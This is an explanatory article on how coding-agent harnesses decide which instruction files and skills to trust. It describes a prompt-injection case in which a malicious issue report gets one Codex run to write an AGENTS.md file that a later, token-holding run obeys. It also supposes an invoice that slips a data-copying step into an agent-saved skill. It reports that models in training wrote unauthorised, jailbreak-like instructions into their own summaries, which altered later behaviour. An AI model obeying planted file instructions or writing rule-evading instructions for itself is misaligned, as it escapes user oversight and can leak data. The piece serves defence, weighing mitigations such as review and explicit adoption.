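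Elad Meged of Novee Security found a case where the file clearly gave an attacker more power. OpenAI used Codex to find duplicate issue reports in its own repository. One Codex run read and classified a report, which any outsider could have written. An ordinary program checked the classification, and then a second Codex run, working in the same folder as the first, used a GitHub access token to apply a label.

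According to Arent's notes on Meged's talk, a malicious report could get the first run to write an AGENTS.md file. The classification was still correct, so the check passed, and the run with the token loaded the attacker's file as its instructions. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes the common problem as a more powerful component relying on an earlier decision that something is safe.

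Unlike a malicious dependency, this attacker could only submit a report until the file let them influence a run that had an access token. OpenAI's judgement about the dependency therefore doesn't apply to workflows in which a later run has more privileges than an earlier one.

OpenAI split the workflow into separate jobs, each with its own copy of the project. According to Arent, OpenAI also made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files. In September, though, *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) still advised Codex users to block edits to AGENTS.md themselves. OpenAI's repair may not protect people with similar workflows.

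### Skills the agent writes for itself

An agent can also save a skill for later use. Suppose it has worked out how to read one supplier's unusual invoices and the user says, "Remember how you did that". The agent writes a skill and puts it in the user's skills folder. If one of the invoices contained a request for copies of all payment tables, the agent might include that as a step. A month later, the harness would load the skill as the user's own.

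This skill is hard to attribute to a single author because the model chose the words, the user asked for them and the supplier contributed a step. Under the FIDES rule, any untrusted input makes the output untrusted, so the skill would be labeled untrusted, but only if the harness kept the label with the saved file. A record that names only the user or the agent would omit the most important fact, that the supplier's text influenced the skill.

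Agents can write bad instructions even without an attacker. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure on 16 September that, during training, some models had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries that replace a long conversation. In one training run for an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. At least one of the false instructions changed later behaviour. These were summaries rather than skills, but a saved skill could carry such an instruction into many more sessions.

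Popular AI recommends treating any text as a security boundary if one agent writes it and a later one trusts it. It recommends recording the text's origin, checking its contents and setting permissions that the text can't change. Vaughan recommends that teams review AGENTS.md as they review code. The agent shouldn't be able to write to the file during an automated run, and changes should take effect only after someone approves them.

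Promoting skills for good behaviour, as the tiered frameworks do, is less suitable as the only check. The saved invoice skill might run correctly for months if its extra step applied only to payments above a certain amount. A person who read the skill before its first reuse would be more likely to notice that step, particularly if the harness showed which invoices the agent had read.

### Location, author or adoption

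A harness could decide which local files to follow by where they are, by who wrote them, or by whether the user has explicitly accepted them. The rules give different results:

| File | Location | Recorded author | Explicit adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill the user wrote | Agent follows it | Agent follows it if the record is reliable | Agent follows it once the user accepts it |
| AGENTS.md saved by a web page | Agent follows it if the user trusts the folder | Agent ignores it, because the author is unknown | Agent ignores it until the user accepts it |
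| Settings changed by a teammate | Harness applies them | Depends on whether the user trusts the teammate | Harness applies them after someone approves the change |
| Skill the agent wrote after reading an invoice | Agent follows it | Record should name the agent and the invoice | Agent waits until the user has reviewed it |

Trusting files by their location is the most convenient rule. It works well in a folder that only the user can change, but few working folders meet that condition.

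Trust by author would be difficult for a harness to enforce, though it sounds more reliable. A harness can record which files it edited with its own tools, but it may have no record of whether the user or a script changed a file through another program. A teammate's name on a change is also weak evidence of authorship if someone has taken over the teammate's account. Even a known author doesn't establish what the user wants, since people often follow a colleague's instructions and sometimes save drafts they don't want an agent to use.

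Explicit adoption comes closest to showing whether the user wants the agent to follow a particular text. The harness would pin the accepted version and ask again if the file changed. In a team, approving a change to the project's main version could count as adoption. An unattended run could then use only the instruction files from that approved version and ignore any in an outsider's proposed changes.

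Like other approvals, adoption depends on people reading what they accept, and an active project could produce many requests. The harness could reduce them by also recording the author and not asking about edits the user made in its own interface.

Accepting a file's instructions also shouldn't automatically accept everything else in the folder. A harness could ask separately about hooks and servers.
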